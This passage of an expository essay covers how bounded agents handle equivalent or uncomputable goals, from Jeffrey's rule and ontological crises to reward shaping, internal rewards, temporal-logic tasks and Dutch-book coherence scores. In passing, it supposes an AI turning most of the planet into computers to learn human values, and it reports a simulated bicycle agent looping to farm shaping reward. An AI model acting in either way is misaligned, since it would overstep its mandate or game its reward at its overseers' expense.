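An agent with an estimate has to decide whether to act on it or improve it, like the agent that could divide by 83 before choosing between doors 83 and 89. Suppose the prize is now 1 and the agent already favours door 89, with probability 0.7 against 0.3. Opening door 89 at once is worth 0.7, while finishing the calculation makes the prize certain, so finishing is worth up to 0.3. In general, the most an agent should pay to learn U exactly is

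E[max U(*a*)] − max E[U(*a*)],

which is the average value of the best action once the agent knows U, minus the value of the action that looks best now.

An agent that can't finish the computation may still be able to run a rough test. Suppose a test names the right door with probability *r*, whichever door that is. If *r* is 0.8, an agent that follows the test gets the prize 80% of the time, compared with 70% if it opens door 89 without testing, so the test is worth 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1. If *r* is 0.7 or less, the test is worth nothing, because the agent would do at least as well by opening door 89 whatever the result.

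An agent with Christiano's goal could stop thinking once every plausible output of the program ranks the same action first. More computing cannot then improve the choice, although the exact value of U may be as uncertain as before.

The same arithmetic could justify an enormous amount of computing if the prize is the whole future of humanity, because the 0.3 is a fraction of the prize. An AI might conclude that it should turn most of the planet into computers to find out what people want. Doing so is itself an action, and the person in the simulation would presumably judge it to be very bad, but this only prevents it if the AI's estimates are already good enough to predict that judgement.

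### Preferences over propositions

An agent that cannot calculate how good a complete world is can still have opinions about parts of it. Demski (2020) builds a theory of preference on this idea in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*. He argues against a view he calls reductive utility, which holds that a world is a complete physical configuration of the universe, that a rational agent's preferences give each world a number, and that a program can compute this number to any accuracy.

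The last requirement excludes some simple preferences. Suppose an agent gets a utility of 10 if it ever presses a button and −10 if it never does. A program that reads through the history of the world can output 10 when it reaches the day the agent presses the button. If the agent never presses it, the program reads forever without outputting −10, because no finite part of the history can show that the agent never will. So no program can compute this utility function.

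Demski's alternative comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. In their theory, the agent assigns probabilities and values directly to propositions, such as "I press the button this week". The theory doesn't need complete worlds, since every proposition may leave some detail open. The values only have to fit together. For two propositions X and Y that cannot both be true, Jeffrey's rule is

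U(X or Y) = [P(X) · U(X) + P(Y) · U(Y)] / [P(X) + P(Y)].

So the value of a proposition is an average of the values of the ways it could come true, weighted by their probabilities.

The agent with the button can now manage without reading an infinite history. Suppose it gives probability 0.45 to pressing on day 1, 0.225 to day 2, and so on, halving each day, which leaves 0.1 for never pressing. Its situation is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. After one day without a press, the probability that it ever presses falls to about 0.82 and the value to 6.4. After ten such days the value is about −9.8. Each update takes a line of arithmetic. (An agent that could see this would press at once, for a certain 10.)

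A reviewer of the essay objects that the updates are not always so easy. Suppose nature picks a program at random, and the button goes down on day *n* if the program halts after exactly *n* steps. Anyone can simulate as many days as they like. But the probability that the button ever goes down is Chaitin's constant, the probability that a random program halts, which no algorithm can compute to arbitrary accuracy. The reviewer also finds the theory incomplete because it does not specify the language of the propositions or how their values should change with observation.

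Demski hoped that logical induction would supply the missing parts. The agent would replace its utility function with a logically uncertain variable and could update its estimate of that variable in any way that doesn't let efficient traders exploit it. He has not worked this out in detail, and the reviewer was not convinced it would work. In a later comment, Demski conceded that he had set up a false dichotomy by treating computability as part of the view he was attacking, since someone can accept a utility function on worlds without requiring it to be computable.

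For a goal like Christiano's, the dispute about uncomputable preferences matters less than it seems to, because an agent that has to choose today can't wait for a program that halts after 10¹⁰⁰ years, even though its output is computable. The agent needs a way to value "I open door 89" without first valuing every complete world in which it opens that door, and Jeffrey's rule allows that.

### When two goals turn out to be one, or a goal turns out to be impossible

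Logical discoveries can change how an agent should pursue its goals. Let φ be "the agent opens door 89", and ψ "the agent opens the door numbered with the smallest prime factor of 8,633". Suppose the agent cares only about ψ, which it values at 1. If it assigns probability 0.7 to 89 being the smallest factor, it values φ at 0.7. When it finishes factoring and finds that 89 is the smallest factor, the probabilities of "φ and not ψ" and "ψ and not φ" drop to 0. By Jeffrey's rule, φ and ψ then both have the same value as "φ and ψ", which is 1. The agent can value the two descriptions differently while it is uncertain, but not once it is sure that they are equivalent.

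The rule does not settle what to do if the agent started out with both goals. Suppose it has three orders and can open only one door:

1. Open door 89, worth 1.
2. Open the door numbered with the smallest prime factor of 8,633, worth 1.
3. Open door 12, worth 1.5.

Before factoring, door 89 is worth 1 + 0.7 = 1.7, so the agent prefers it to door 12. After factoring, door 89 fulfils two orders and is worth 2. But suppose the second order only restated the first. Door 89 is then worth 1, and the agent should open door 12. The two orders have the same content in either case, so the agent cannot use logic to decide whether to add their values or merge them. That depends on whether two customers each wanted the door open or one customer repeated himself. An agent that knew it should merge equivalent orders would have valued door 89 at 1 from the start, and factoring would not have changed its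 choice.

An impossible goal is harder to handle. In 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that nobody can construct a square equal in area to a given circle with only a compass and an unmarked ruler. If an agent with this goal holds to its content, no possible world satisfies the goal, so every action serves it equally well and the agent chooses according to its other goals. If the agent holds to the wording, it looks for whatever comes closest, perhaps a very good approximation or an exact square drawn with other tools. The approximation would satisfy a gardener who wanted a square flower bed as large as her round one, but not a geometer who wanted to solve the ancient puzzle. As with the jammed door, the agent needs to know something about the goal's purpose that neither its content nor its wording supplies.

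A related problem arises when an agent changes its picture of the physical world. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right end. It then discovers that there are five places. The goals "stand at the right end" and "stand in the fourth place from the left" were equivalent under the old model but differ under the new one, so the agent has to choose between them.

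De Blanc's method matches the states of the old and new models by how they behave, not by the words that describe them. Each model has a finite set of hidden states, with probabilities for how each action changes the state and for what the agent then observes. De Blanc looks for two maps, one from the new states to the old and one back, that let each model approximate the other's predictions. If we translate a new state into the old model, predict an action's effect there, and translate the result back, we should get nearly what the new model predicts directly. He measures each mismatch by how badly one set of probabilities approximates the other, and has a computer search for the maps that minimize the total in both directions. A new state then gets the utility of the old state it maps to, or a weighted average if it maps to several.

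In the corridor, the search maps the two ends of the new five-place corridor to the two ends of the old four-place one. It maps the new second place to the old second and the new fourth to the old third, and it splits the middle place about equally between the old second and third. So the agent should stand at the right end, which de Blanc considers the most plausible answer. If the agent had wanted to stand in the old third place, the same map would give the new fourth place a utility of 1 and the middle place about 0.5.

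The result is based on a very small example. The search got stuck at several different answers, and de Blanc reports the best of ten runs. He calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models.

His paper does not discuss logical discoveries, but its method suggests how they differ from the discoveries it does discuss. Suppose the agent's old model includes impossible worlds where 83 is the smallest prime factor of 8,633, and the agent has assigned utilities to those too. When it learns that the factor is 89, it removes some states from its model. Every remaining state maps to itself and keeps its utility, so the agent has nothing to translate. But if the goal proves impossible, the removed states include every state the agent wanted. It would then have to assign utility to possible states for resembling impossible ones, and the corridor example gives no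 evidence about how well that would work.

Stating goals in everyday concepts rather than in terms of a low-level model avoids some translation, but not all of it. De Blanc mentions an agent that defines the temperature of a room by the movement of its atoms, and is at a loss when it adopts a quantum theory in which atoms are not basic. *Embedded Agency* observes that human values are not tied to the lowest level, which is why people can keep them when their theory of physics changes. But AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) discusses how an AI should extend even everyday concepts, such as "mass" when it learns about special relativity, or "hot dog" when it sees a new combination of sausage and bread. In relativity, physicists have used "mass" both for a quantity that grows with speed and for one that doesn't, so an order to keep something's mass constant would now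 have two readings instead of one.

### Pursuing errors in the estimate

An agent that picks the action with the highest estimate tends to pick one that it has overestimated. Suppose 1,000 actions all have a true value of 0.5, and the agent's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest estimate will typically be about 0.82, and it belongs to the action the agent overestimates most. If some actions are harder to judge than others, the harder ones are most likely to get the highest estimate.

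The worry is about whether the agent's probabilities are trustworthy enough, not about maximising expected value as such. An agent that knew its actions were all about equally good would move every estimate back towards 0.5. In general, if E[U(*a*)] is the true average of U(*a*) over all cases in which the agent would have the same evidence, choosing the action with the highest estimate leads to no disappointment on average. A logical inductor's prices can be trusted because bets are eventually settled and careless traders lose their money. But nobody will ever finish running Christiano's program, so any trader who bets on its output will wait indefinitely for the bet to be settled.

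A different definition of the goal makes some checking possible. In *Implementing our considered judgment*, Christiano imagines a function J that answers questions. He takes a few days to answer a question himself, and may consult J as often as he likes. If his answers always match J's, then J reflects his considered judgement, because thinking further with its help would change nothing. Brouwer's theorem, which is also used to find a logical inductor's prices, guarantees that at least one such function exists if its answers can be random. Anyone with a candidate for J can test it on any question with a few days' work. However, passing these tests doesn't show that J's answers are good, because every possible J would pass if Christiano simply deferred to it on everything.

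Some mistakes can survive even in a logical inductor. Demski considers a version of the button problem where waiting has some benefit. If each day of delay adds 0.1 to the 10 for pressing, then on the first day waiting looks better as long as the agent assigns a probability below about 1 in 200 to never pressing. An agent based on logical induction could put off pressing forever, each day expecting to press later. The belief that it will press on some future day is consistent with everything it will ever observe, and logical induction does not guarantee that such beliefs converge to the truth.

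More accurate estimates would not help if the program itself gave the wrong answer, because the AI would only find the wrong actions sooner. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* argues that the outcome could depend heavily on choices that look merely technical, such as how long to run the simulation or whether the simulated person gets hungry. Hunger makes people less charitable and worse at analysis, but the capacity to suffer also seems to be part of what makes them care about others. The simulated person might settle on a function U′ that is close but not identical to the right one, U. Goodhart's law says that a good measure tends to stop being one when people optimise for it, so the actions that maximise U′ could still be very different from those that maximise U.

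Christiano's answer to errors of estimation is that an AI will behave sensibly when it is unsure what the reflection would conclude. This is reasonable if the AI becomes good at predicting human judgements before it becomes powerful. *Three Approaches to "Friendliness"* suggests that the order may be the reverse, since designs like Christiano's seem to need superhuman optimisation before they can solve their philosophical problems. Such an AI could find very unusual actions while it was still bad at predicting what the person would think of them.

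## How equivalent rewards and task formulas lead to different behaviour

Nobody could run the program that defines Christiano's goal, but most goals that engineers give to agents are far easier to calculate. Even with these goals, a bounded agent can behave differently when the same goal is written in another form. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect *reward*, a number it receives after each step. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, and the *return* is the total reward a policy earns over time. Later rewards usually count for less, because each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, such as 0.9.

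### The form and the meaning of a reward

Doubling every reward doubles every policy's return, so the ordering of policies stays the same. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare this to language, where an active sentence and its passive counterpart have different forms but describe the same event. They treat a reward function as the form of a goal, and the ordering of policies it produces as the goal's meaning.

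More goals count as equivalent by this standard than by logical equivalence. The two descriptions of door 89 share a single utility function, but two reward functions can give different numbers at every step and still rank all policies the same way. The standard is also much coarser than hyperintensional intention, where an agent may intend a goal under only one of two equivalent descriptions.

Some tasks cannot be expressed with the usual kind of reward. Suppose an agent walks through two rooms, turns a switch left or right in each, and should set both switches the same way. If the reward depends only on the room and the setting of its switch, the return is one number for the first switch plus another for the second. The combined return of left–left and right–right therefore equals that of left–right and right–left, so the two good policies cannot both beat the two bad ones. Abel and Ho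 cite a 2021 theorem about this limitation and a 2023 result that a reward of this kind can express a preference exactly when the preference satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and one further condition about time.

Abel and Ho claim that two forms of a goal with the same meaning can differ in what they let an agent compute. For example, agents that learn the whole distribution of possible returns rank policies the same way as agents that learn only the average, but the extra detail can help them in new situations. Similarly, "cook at home more" is easier to plan for than "eat out less", because it is easier to start with one dish than with all the restaurants to avoid. These two goals are only roughly equivalent, though, since someone who eats at friends' homes every night can eat out less without cooking more.

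The form of goals also matters when an agent combines them. Abel and Ho describe a rat that may want a big cheese and a small blue one, or the big cheese and a small pink one. If it averaged the best routes for these two goals, it would walk straight to the big cheese and miss both small ones. To get all three, it has to combine the goals before planning.

The ordering of policies does not contain enough information to combine goals. When opening door 89 is an agent's only goal, rewards of 1 and 10 for opening it give the same ordering of policies. But if the agent can open only one door and opening door 12 earns a reward of 3, it chooses door 12 when door 89 is worth 1, and door 89 when door 89 is worth 10.

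### Shaping a reward

If reward comes only at the end of a long task, a learner may go a long time without any, so engineers often add smaller rewards along the way. This practice is called reward shaping, and it can go wrong. In a 1998 experiment, an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle got extra reward for progress towards its destination, and it learned to ride in a loop and collect that reward again and again.

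Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions are safe. The engineer gives each state *s* a number φ(*s*), called its potential. When the agent moves from *s* to *s*′, it receives the extra reward

F(*s*, *s*′) = γφ(*s*′) − φ(*s*).

The agent gains by moving to a state with higher potential and loses by moving back. Abel and Ho illustrate this with a marathon runner who wants to beat her time from the day before. She must also dislike getting slower, or her best plan would be to keep slowing down and speeding up again.

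Shaping does not change the ordering of policies, because the extra rewards cancel. When the agent arrives in a state, it gains γ times that state's potential. When it leaves one step later, it loses the full potential, but the delay multiplies this loss by γ. After T steps, all that remains of the extra rewards is

γᵀφ(*s*_T) − φ(*s*₀),

where *s*₀ is the starting state and *s*_T the latest one. The first term is zero if the task ends in a state with potential 0, and it shrinks to zero if the task goes on forever and the potentials have a limit. Shaping therefore lowers the return of every policy by φ(*s*₀), and the order stays the same. Stanford's *CS234 ProblemSession2 Solutions* give the matching proof for single actions: shaping lowers the optimal value of every action in a state by that state's potential, so the best action is still the best.

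Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Any other change to the rewards, except multiplying them all by a positive number, can make a worse policy look best in some environment.

Consider a corridor with three places, numbered 0, 1 and 2. The agent starts at place 0 and can step forward, step back or stay. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching place 2, where the task ends, and γ is 0.9. Walking straight there earns

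0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

Now give the places potentials of 0, 0.5 and 0. The step from 0 to 1 earns 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, and the step from 1 to 2 earns 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0.5 = 0.5. The return is

0.45 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.9.

An agent that plans to the end of the corridor has no reason to act differently under the two rewards. But suppose an agent looks only one step ahead and takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Under the original reward, every action at place 0 earns nothing, so the agent picks one at random. Under the shaped reward, stepping forward earns 0.45 and staying earns 0, so it steps forward. At place 1, finishing is the best next step under both rewards.

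Shaping can also harm this agent. If place 1 has a potential of −0.5, the first step gives a reward of −0.45, and an agent that looks one step ahead stays at place 0 forever, even though the return for walking straight to the end is still 0.9.

The last row of this table shows an unsafe addition, a bonus of 0.5 each time the agent enters place 1, with no penalty for leaving.

| Reward | Agent that looks one step ahead | Agent that plans to the end |
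|---|---|---|
| 1 for reaching place 2 | Moves at random at place 0 | Walks straight to place 2 |
| The same, with potentials 0, 0.5, 0 | Walks straight to place 2 | Walks straight to place 2 |
| The same, with potentials 0, −0.5, 0 | Stays at place 0 | Walks straight to place 2 |
| The same, plus 0.5 for each entry into place 1 | Walks straight to place 2 | Walks between places 0 and 1 forever |

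The bonus works well for the short-sighted agent. But the agent that plans ahead calculates that finishing earns 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4, while walking back and forth forever earns 0.5/(1 − 0.81), or about 2.6.

The best potential for a state is the highest return the agent can earn from there, which is 0.9 at place 0 and 1 at place 1. Every correct step then earns 0 and every other step earns less, so the agent only needs to look one step ahead. But the engineer has to solve the whole problem to find these potentials, just as someone who writes "door 89" on an order has already done the factoring for the agent.

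For many learning agents, shaping has only a temporary effect. An agent that learns a separate value for every action in every state makes the same updates with a shaped reward as it would if it kept the original reward and its starting estimates were raised by the potentials. The potentials therefore act as a first guess, and enough experience will correct a bad one. An agent that can look only one step ahead and learns no values can't make this correction, so it keeps acting on the bad potentials.

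Most successful work in robotics has nevertheless used simpler bonuses without Ng and colleagues' guarantee, according to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023).

A change to the reward may also preserve the best policy but alter how the others rank. In the corridor, an engineer could impose a penalty of 5 for stepping back from place 1. Walking straight to the end would still be best, but a policy that steps back once would now rank below one that never moves. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse et al., 2022) characterises all the changes that preserve the best policies in a given task. Abel and Ho define meaning by the whole ordering, but when they discuss shaping they mention only the best behaviour. Preserving the best policy is enough for an agent that always finds it, but a bounded agent may have to settle for a worse one,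 so the order of the worse policies matters too.

### The best program for a given machine

An agent that can look only one step ahead does not get better by trying harder, but its designer can choose a better reward for it. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, give the formal definition of bounded optimality, the standard that Oesterheld and colleagues criticise because programs that meet it are generally hard to find. Let M be a machine and **E** a set of environments with a probability for each. V(*l*, M, **E**) is the expected utility of what happens when M runs program *l*. Then:

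*A program is bounded-optimal if V(*l*, M, **E**) is at least as high for it as for any other program that M can run.*

A perfectly rational agent, in contrast, has to be the best of all possible mappings from observations to actions, including those that no program could carry out in time. In Russell and Subramanian's chess example, a program that searched every line of play to the end would choose the right move but lose on time. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2 to the power of 2²⁶ different programs, and at least one of them must have the best expected results in a tournament. A definition that requires only the best program for a given machine can therefore be met, even though nobody knows which program that is.

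The best program may use a method that gives worse answers than a slower one. Russell and Subramanian consider three procedures for choosing an action. They take 2, 5 and 7 seconds, and their answers are worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The agent has to act at a deadline that is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds, and it gets nothing if it has no answer by then. The slowest procedure finishes in time with probability 0.3, so running it alone is worth 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The 5-second procedure is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Running all three in order, from fastest to slowest, is also worth 0.25.

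The utility function in this definition is the designer's, and Russell and Subramanian point out that the agent's program need not represent it. In the three-place corridor, if the designer's machine can look only one step ahead, a program with potentials of 0, 0.5 and 0 reaches place 2 sooner on average than one with the designer's own reward.

### Giving a bounded agent a different goal

*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) went further than shaping and gave bounded agents rewards that were not equivalent to the designer's.

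In their first experiment, a simulated bird lives on a 3 × 3 grid whose rows are dead-end corridors with walls between them. A worm sits at the end of one corridor. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible. The bird can see the worm and learns how its movements work, but it plans only *d* steps ahead. In the worst case, it would have to look 8 steps ahead to foresee a meal. If it is rewarded only for eating and can't foresee a meal within *d* steps, all its actions look equally good and it moves at random.

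Sorg and colleagues therefore tried internal rewards of the form

β₁ · (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β₂ · (1 − 1/*c*),

where *c* is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. With a positive β₂, the bird earns something for doing what it has not done recently, which makes it explore systematically. For each planning depth from 0 to 9, they searched for the weights that led the bird to eat the most worms over 10,000 steps. They then compared the result with the designer's own reward over 200 trials of 200,000 steps.

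At depth 0 the bird moves at random whatever its reward, and at depth 8 or more the designer's reward already makes it behave optimally. In between, the internal reward helped a great deal, at some depths at least as much as two extra steps of planning.

Three more experiments let the bird plan as far ahead as it liked but limited it in other ways:

- **Hidden worm.** The bird sees the worm only when it is standing on it, and does not keep track of which corridors it has just found empty.
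- **Dark room.** Two places in the middle of the grid look the same to the bird, so its model of the grid is wrong there.
- **Wind.** A fan blows the bird away from the worm, but the bird's model assumes that its movements do not depend on where the worm is.

In the dark-room and wind environments, the internal reward included a penalty for going where the bird's model had recently made bad predictions. The table gives the number of worms per 1,000 steps. In the hidden-worm environment, the reference agent keeps track of where the worm could be. In the other two, it is the best agent that avoids the difficult places.

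| Environment | Random movement | Designer's reward | Best internal reward | Reference agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden worm | 6.0 | 0.009 | 74.5 | 115.3 |
| Dark room | 4.4 | 13.8 | 89.5 | 90.3 |
| Wind | 1.8 | 33.5 | 80.6 | 82.6 |

The most striking case is the hidden worm, where the bird with the designer's reward ate about one worm every 116,000 steps, some 700 times worse than moving at random. The best internal reward gave almost seven times as much weight to novelty as to eating. In the dark room, the bird with the designer's reward kept going in and out on the same side, expecting to come out sometimes on the other. With the internal reward, it took the longer way round.

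The weights did not have to be exact. The reward that worked best in the dark room earned 78.2 worms per 1,000 steps in the wind, close to the 80.6 earned by the reward chosen for the wind. A fifth experiment used a standard test problem in which an agent swings up a two-part arm. Extra reward for the height of the arm's tip helped at every setting except the coarsest.

All this supports the claim that a bounded agent can serve a goal better by pursuing another one. It is weaker evidence about equivalent goals, because a reward for novelty changes the ordering of policies. Like the bonus for entering place 1 of the corridor, a novelty reward is therefore also risky if the agent later improves. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an unbounded agent would gain nothing from an internal reward. A designer who uses an internal reward may therefore have to choose it again whenever the agent gets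 better at planning, while a reward shaped by potentials can stay the same.

Someone also has to find the internal reward. Sorg and colleagues did this by simulating the agent with many different weights, but *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018) points out that this would take too long for a reward with many parameters. In a follow-up, *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (2010), Sorg, Lewis and Singh developed a method that adjusts the reward gradually while the agent acts.

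### Tasks written in temporal logic

Engineers can also state a task as a formula, for example in linear temporal logic, which adds a few operators to "and", "or" and "not". "Eventually *a*" is true of a history if *a* is true at some point in it, "always *a*" if *a* is true throughout, and "*a* until *b*" if *b* becomes true at some point and *a* is true at every point before that. Because the formulas describe whole histories, they can express tasks that depend on more than the latest state, such as setting two switches the same way.

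Two formulas are logically equivalent if they are true of exactly the same histories. "Eventually *a* or eventually *b*" is equivalent to "eventually (*a* or *b*)", and "always *a*" is equivalent to "not eventually not-*a*". Equivalence is harder to recognise between longer formulas. Deciding whether two formulas are equivalent is PSPACE-complete, which makes it at least as hard as any problem in NP.

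Some methods work for one formula but not for an equivalent one. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (2026) shows how to construct the best policy, but only for formulas with a certain structure. "Eventually room A, and eventually room B" lacks that structure, but it is equivalent to "eventually the agent is in one of the rooms and, then or later, in the other". The paper uses this kind of rewriting to apply its method to many such formulas. Other formulas, such as "always (*p* or eventually (*q* and eventually *r*))", have no equivalent with the right structure.

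Researchers also train neural networks to carry out formulas they have not seen before. A method called LTL2Action gives the network the formula's syntax tree, a diagram of how its parts fit together. The network then has to learn what "until" and "eventually" mean from experience. Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, do more of the logical work before the network sees the task. Their method, StructLTL, has four steps:

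1. A standard algorithm turns the formula into an automaton, a set of states joined by arrows that keeps track of how much of the task the agent has done. For "eventually red", there is an arrow from "not done" to "done", which the automaton follows when the agent reaches a red zone. Some states count as accepting, and the agent satisfies the formula if the automaton can visit accepting states infinitely often.
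2. A search finds paths through the automaton that lead to a loop with an accepting state in it.
3. For each arrow on a path, another algorithm writes the shortest condition under which the automaton follows that arrow, and the shortest condition the agent must avoid. Suppose four facts *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* can each be true or false, and the automaton follows an arrow if the true ones are *a* alone, *a* and *b*, *a* and *d*, or *a*, *b* and *d*. The condition is then "*a* and not *c*".
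4. The network receives the conditions for one path, in order, and chooses actions. If there are several paths, it takes the one that it estimates it is most likely to complete.

Jackermeier and colleagues tested the methods on 18 tasks that an agent can finish, in a simulated landscape of coloured zones and a simulated warehouse. They trained each method ten times and ran 512 attempts per task each time. Across the tasks, StructLTL's average success rate ranged from 80% to 99%, and LTL2Action's from 6% to 98%.

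Some tasks required looking ahead, because all the green zones disappeared when the agent entered a purple one. GenZ-LTL, a method that considers only the next subgoal, succeeded 49% to 65% of the time on the three tasks designed to test this, compared with 92% to 94% for StructLTL. StructLTL did better because its network's input also described the later steps.

### Whether trained agents treat equivalent formulas alike

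These success rates compare different methods, so they do not show whether a trained agent would behave the same way if somebody replaced its formula with an equivalent one. The design of each method gives some indication of this.

If two formulas produce the same automaton, StructLTL has to treat them alike. The conditions in its third step depend only on which combinations of facts the automaton accepts, not on how the conditions are written. The network also adds up its representations of the parts of a condition, so their order doesn't matter. However, the algorithm in the first step can turn equivalent formulas into different automata, and the network may then receive different sequences of conditions.

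LTL2Action has less protection against treating equivalent formulas differently. "Always *a*" and "not eventually not-*a*" have different syntax trees, so the network receives different inputs. The network may learn to respond to both in the same way, but its design doesn't guarantee this.

A stronger guarantee exists for tasks that an agent can finish. *Provably Correct Automata Embeddings for Optimal Automata-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a network to turn automata into lists of numbers that a policy can use. It proves that a network that fully achieves the training objective gives two automata the same numbers exactly when they are bisimilar, meaning they respond the same way to every sequence of events and so state the same task. A network that falls short of the objective may still give bisimilar automata slightly different numbers. *Semantically Labelled Automata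 for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (2026) has the looser aim of giving similar representations to automaton states with similar meanings. It does this by labelling each state with formulas for what remains to be done.

Another approach is to simplify a complicated formula before giving it to the agent. *Bridging Logic and Learning* (2025) does something close to this for signal temporal logic, a version for continuous measurements. It represents each formula by its meaning and trains a network to write a formula with that meaning, which is often simpler than the original. On 3,000 test formulas, the new formula typically disagreed with the original about roughly 3% of the histories, so an agent given the new formula would have a slightly different goal.

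Searches of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that gave a trained agent two equivalent temporal-logic formulas and compared its behaviour, although researchers have made such comparisons with language models. An experimenter could simply run one agent from the same starting situations with each formula and compare its success rates and routes. LTL2Action would be the natural agent to test first, because its network has to learn which formulas are equivalent. For StructLTL, the informative pairs would be equivalent formulas that produce different automata.

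## What a trader can win by rewording the same bet or goal

If an agent responds differently to two equivalent formulas, the only harm may be that it takes a worse route. If it also trades, it can lose money to anyone who knows the formulas are equivalent.

Suppose an agent gives a probability of 0.4 to "door 89 is locked" and 0.6 to "the door numbered with the smallest prime factor of 8,633 is locked". It will buy or sell a $1 ticket on the first statement for 40 cents, and one on the second for 60 cents. A trader buys the first ticket from the agent and sells it the second. The trader keeps 20 cents either way, because each owes the other a dollar if the door is locked and neither ticket pays if it isn't.

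### Paying to go round in a circle

An agent can also lose money by swapping goals, without betting on anything. Suppose three cards each entitle the holder to whatever is behind one door:

- **Card P:** door 89.
- **Card Q:** the door numbered with the smallest prime factor of 8,633.
- **Card R:** door 12.

The agent prefers P to R and R to Q, and would pay a cent for either improvement. It starts with card Q.

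1. It pays a cent to swap Q for R.
2. It pays another cent to swap R for P.
3. The trader points out that P is a claim to the door numbered with the smallest prime factor of 8,633, and the agent now values its card as it values Q.

The agent now has the same claim it started with and two cents less, and the trader can repeat the swaps. Economists call this a money pump. It works only if the agent holds both preferences strongly enough to pay to act on them, values its card by the description it heard last, judges each swap separately, and keeps trading the same way after the first round.

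The third step would fail against an agent that has not factored 8,633. Because that agent thinks P is worth more than Q, it would want at least as much money to go back from P to Q as it was willing to pay to get from Q to P. The trader can still profit by giving it P for Q and some cash, since the two cards are worth exactly the same, but this repeats the ticket trade. The full circle works only on an agent that knows the cards are equivalent and still ranks them differently. It also requires card R, because if the trader offered P for Q directly, the agent would see the two descriptions side by side and might well refuse to pay the cent.

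### The largest sure profit

With more than two statements, it is harder to see what a trader could win. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, give a general measure, which they use to score 15 language models. Suppose an agent states probabilities p₁, …, pₙ for n statements. List every outcome, meaning every combination of true and false that the logical connections between the statements allow. Let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if statement i is true in outcome j, and 0 if it is false. The trader chooses a stake bᵢ on each statement, which is positive if he buys tickets from the agent and negative if he sells them. His largest guaranteed profit is

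ℓ(p) = max over b of [ min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], where Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

The sum is what he earns in outcome j, the minimum is what he earns in his worst outcome, and the maximum is the most he can guarantee himself by choosing his stakes. The limit on the total stake is needed because he could otherwise double his profit by doubling every bet. The problem is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly unless the list of outcomes is enormous.

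The trader's largest guaranteed profit also equals the distance from the agent's probabilities to the nearest coherent ones, measured by the largest change to any single probability. We can show this by adding an opponent who chooses a probability for each outcome to make the trader's average profit as small as possible. If the trader chooses first, the opponent can do no better than to put all the probability on the trader's worst outcome, so the largest guaranteed profit stays the same. By a minimax theorem, it also stays the same if the opponent chooses first. The trader then does best by staking everything on the statement where the agent's probability is furthest from the opponent's, and his average profit is exactly that gap. So the opponent chooses the coherent probabilities that make the largest gap as small as possible.

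For example, at most one door holds a prize. An agent gives 0.4 to door 89, 0.4 to door 97, and 0.9 to "door 89 or door 97". The last number should be the sum of the other two. The trader buys a third of a ticket on each single door and sells the agent a third of a ticket on the pair. He pays 0.8/3 and receives 0.9/3. If either door has the prize, he collects a third of a dollar and pays out the same amount, and otherwise no ticket pays. His sure profit is

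(0.9 − 0.8)/3 = 0.1/3,

or about 3.3 cents per dollar of total stake. The nearest coherent probabilities are about 0.433, 0.433 and 0.867, each 0.1/3 away from the agent's. Nothing closer will do, because if all three numbers moved by less than that, the first two would still add up to less than the third.

If an agent assigns probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 to two wordings of the same bet, the trader makes 10 cents by buying half a $1 ticket on the first and selling half a ticket on the second. The nearest coherent probabilities are 0.5 for both wordings.

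An agent can score zero and still be poorly informed. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent. The score also depends on which statements we ask about, and adding more never lowers it.

### Who decides what is possible

To fill in M, we have to decide which outcomes are possible. If we add one outcome where door 89 is locked but the door numbered with the smallest prime factor of 8,633 is not, and another where the reverse is true, then 0.4 and 0.6 are coherent and there is no longer a sure profit.

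In *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, Pettigrew (2020) treats the choice of which worlds count as central to the Dutch book argument. The argument assumes that it is irrational to choose one option when another is better in every possible world. If only the actual world counted, everyone who lost a bet would be irrational. If exactly the metaphysically possible worlds counted, it could be irrational not to know that Stokely Carmichael and Kwame Ture were the same man. Pettigrew takes up Hacking's 1967 proposal that the relevant worlds are the *personally possible* ones, which the agent has not yet ruled out by observation, reasoning or any other means.

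Pettigrew's example has three sentences, A, B and C, where C is in fact "A or B". An agent that has not noticed this has eight personally possible worlds, one for each way of making the sentences true or false, and no probabilities expose it to a sure loss. Once it notices that C is "A or B", four worlds remain. C must then be at least as probable as A and as B, and its probability can be no more than the sum of theirs. If the agent then learns that A and B exclude each other, three worlds remain, and the probability of C must equal that sum. The table gives the largest sure profit at each stage for two sets of prices.

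| What the agent has worked out | Worlds left | A, B, C at 0.4, 0.4, 0.9 | A, B, C at 0.4, 0.4, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| C is "A or B" | 4 | 0.1/3 | 0 |
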